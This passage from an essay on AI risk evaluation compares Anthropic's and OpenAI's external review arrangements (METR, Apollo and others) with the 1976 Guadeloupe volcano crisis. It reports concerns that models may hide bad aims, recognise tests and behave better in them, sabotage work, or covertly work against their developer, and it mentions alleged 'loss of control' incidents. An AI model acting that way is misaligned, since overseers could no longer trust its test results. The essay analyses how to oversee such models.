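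Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had the opposite problem. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous work. The most important question described the event clearly: could the model replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools? But the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. The result would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40 per cent or 0.1 per cent. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggested adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any figure.

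Some researchers have tried expert elicitation instead. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop where experts linked scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to probabilities in a model of cyber risk. It calls the result a preliminary demonstration. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a fuller procedure:

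1. Researchers divide a scenario into parameters, such as the number of attacks and the chance that each succeeds.
2. They choose a measurable indicator of AI ability for each parameter.
3. The same group of experts estimates how the parameter would change at different levels of ability.
4. The experts estimate a second time, and the researchers combine those second answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain attack 100 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does 10 million dollars of damage. The expected loss is 20 million dollars a year. If experts think a model with a given score would raise the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected loss rises by 10 million dollars a year. A developer can compare that increase with the cost of a safeguard, much as Marzocchi and Woo compared the cost of an evacuation with the lives it might save.

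The experts' ranges cover only their uncertainty within the model, so they can't show that the scenario itself is wrong. The network for Guadeloupe had the same weakness, because it had no node for pressure building up in sealed groundwater. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also worried about the cost of elicitation and the shortage of people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. They thought simulating experts with AI models was promising, since the models' estimates can correlate closely with those of human experts. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so adding more simulated experts may not add much independent judgement.

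### Findings and decisions

In 1976, people often inferred a scientist's view of the magma from his view of the evacuation, and vice versa. In its reviews, METR keeps such questions apart by grading the reasoning and information behind each claim, then saying separately whether it agrees.

In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Both can be true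 because a company may set a warning threshold well below the point of real danger.

The separation is harder to keep inside a developer. Anthropic told employees at the start of its survey that their answers would help rule the next safety level "out or in". Five of the 16 did not at first choose the lowest answer, and the company asked those five to clarify their answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but thought that following up only with the more worried employees could bias the result. In its original review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted a "no" for one person who never answered the question directly.

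In Guadeloupe the bias probably ran the other way, because under a zero-risk policy an adviser had more to fear from wrongly reassuring the prefect than from wrongly alarming him. In both cases people knew which decision would follow from their answers. An evaluator could avoid some of this bias by collecting the estimates before anyone says which decision depends on them.

### Dissent with reasons

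METR's first review shows what written dissent can look like. An early draft had 6 significant and 17 minor objections, and the published version had 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. The three remaining significant objections were:

- the model might pursue bad aims without writing them down
- it might recognise tests and behave better in them
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage

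Anthropic published METR's review with its report, along with a review by Anthropic staff. Readers could see which arguments METR rejected and why METR still thought the risk was low. Nobody produced anything comparable during the quarrel between Tazieff and Allègre.

But giving reasons works only if readers can see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and outsiders could not judge between them without seeing it.

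What the public had already read gave some reason for concern. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

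Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up AI development. The second reason is good because wider acceleration is the danger METR was studying, but the redactions still leave the public depending on METR's word. A second evaluator with the same access could check the hidden evidence without publishing it.

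Evaluators also withhold information. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it offered companies a "silent exit" from the exercise and tried not to invite comparisons between them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. These compromises are understandable for a pilot, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them, but a silent exit is a bad idea because the public ought to know when a company has withdrawn from a safety assessment.

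### When a precaution should end

The prefect ordered the evacuation without a rule for letting people return, and the official view was slow to change after the correction about the glass. A developer that says only that it "could not rule out" a risk, or that its safeguards are "precautionary", has similarly not said what result would allow it to remove them.

In 2025, METR suggested that Anthropic identify the evidence that would change its conclusion if it turned out differently, and make more predictions about a model's performance in advance. Both steps would help. For example, a developer might adopt a rule that it will relax biological safeguards if two outside trials, each large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success, both find no such effect. The developer should choose the numbers before it sees the results.

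Volcanic unrest usually dies down, but a released model does not become safer with age. People find new jailbreaks and build better harnesses for it, so an earlier judgment that it was safe can become outdated. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argues for assessing whole companies periodically instead of testing each model once at release. Periodic assessments would also give developers regular chances to drop precautions they no longer need.

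### Who controls the other side's position

Eight days after Tazieff contradicted the official assessment, Allègre proposed removing Tazieff's authority over the observatories. An AI developer can control its critics in more ways, because it may employ them, pay them, decide what they see or approve what they publish.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes two people who said the companies then tried to keep strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted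 only to redact confidential information.

Anthropic has given up some control. It could have vetoed METR's review in May, although it did not. For the November assessments, it could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

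Accenture is the less convincing choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. METR takes donations rather than fees, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.

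OpenAI's closest parallel to Tazieff's removal came in October, when it dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The public evidence does not settle who is right. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. If so, the dismissals have made evaluation harder, whatever the reason for them.

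On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs approval for substantive talks with staff not on an agreed list |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
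| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers only |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The account of the assessment's limits comes largely from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the critics also include AI safety researchers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

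Apollo's terms are better than that criticism suggests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but may not ask for them only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and that assessment seems right.

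By the end of November the two companies had signed agreements and begun to give evaluators access, but the main findings were still to come. Apollo's work alone is due to take four months. McCandlish described METR's November assessment as separate from the embedded programme, so it is not yet evidence of how well that programme works.

### Where the comparison is weak

Unlike La Soufrière, an AI model has an owner that hopes to make money from it. Varet accused Allègre of using the crisis to get research money, but an AI company has far more at stake. Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market flotation ever when METR published its November findings. This financial interest gives a developer a motive to play down danger, though it may also profit from making its product sound powerful. But a developer can stop training a model or switch it off, whereas the prefect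 could only move people away from the volcano.

Testing a model also differs from examining volcanic ash because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In March 2026, METR (2026) named this possibility as its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Test recognition weakens the lesson about second laboratories. If two independent tests each miss a problem 10 per cent of the time, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. But if the model recognises both tests and hides the problem, the second adds nothing. A second evaluator should therefore repeat the test and also look at different evidence, such as records of real use.

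Volcanologists could also count past eruptions. They had only sixteen Caribbean cases, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Similarly, three periods of unrest on Montserrat that ended without an eruption did not show that its volcano was harmless.

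A record of smaller incidents is beginning to accumulate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face break-in is one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Even an accurate count would not show how often small incidents lead to large ones, just as the steam explosions of 1976 did not show whether magma would follow.

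Delaying a release also does much less harm than evacuating people. It loses a company money and may hold up useful research, but it does not force families to live on a school floor for months. Developers should therefore act on a much lower probability of disaster than the prefect needed. However, a delay may also achieve less, because it does not stop the company's competitors, whereas the evacuation protected everyone who left.

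### One statement or open dissent

Volcanologists had good reasons to want a single public message. Times Higher Education's *In the shadow of the volcano* says that rivalries between research groups damaged the reputation of volcanology, and gives Guadeloupe as its example. OpenAI's four assessors could have similar trouble, because they have different access and examine different things. If one finds a problem and another does not, a journalist may present this as a contradiction when they had looked in different places. During an incident, such as AI agents breaking into a company's computers, the company's defenders also need one clear instruction quickly.

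The case for open dissent is that a joint statement can hide from readers how unsure its authors are. In November, most but not all of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The team said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it, but the headline figure was "twice". In its review, METR called it only plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in her own name. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

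Open dissent is more important in AI evaluation than in a volcanic crisis. A public observatory can lead a joint statement about an eruption, but an AI developer holds most of the evidence about its own models and would strongly influence any joint statement. Most model release decisions also allow time for argument. The experiments on public trust suggest that hearing about one disagreement does little harm to experts' credibility.

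Outside emergencies, evaluators could publish a short list of what they agree on, followed by each evaluator's probability for the same defined event, with reasons. They should also say what they could not examine, as Apollo has promised to do in its reports on OpenAI.
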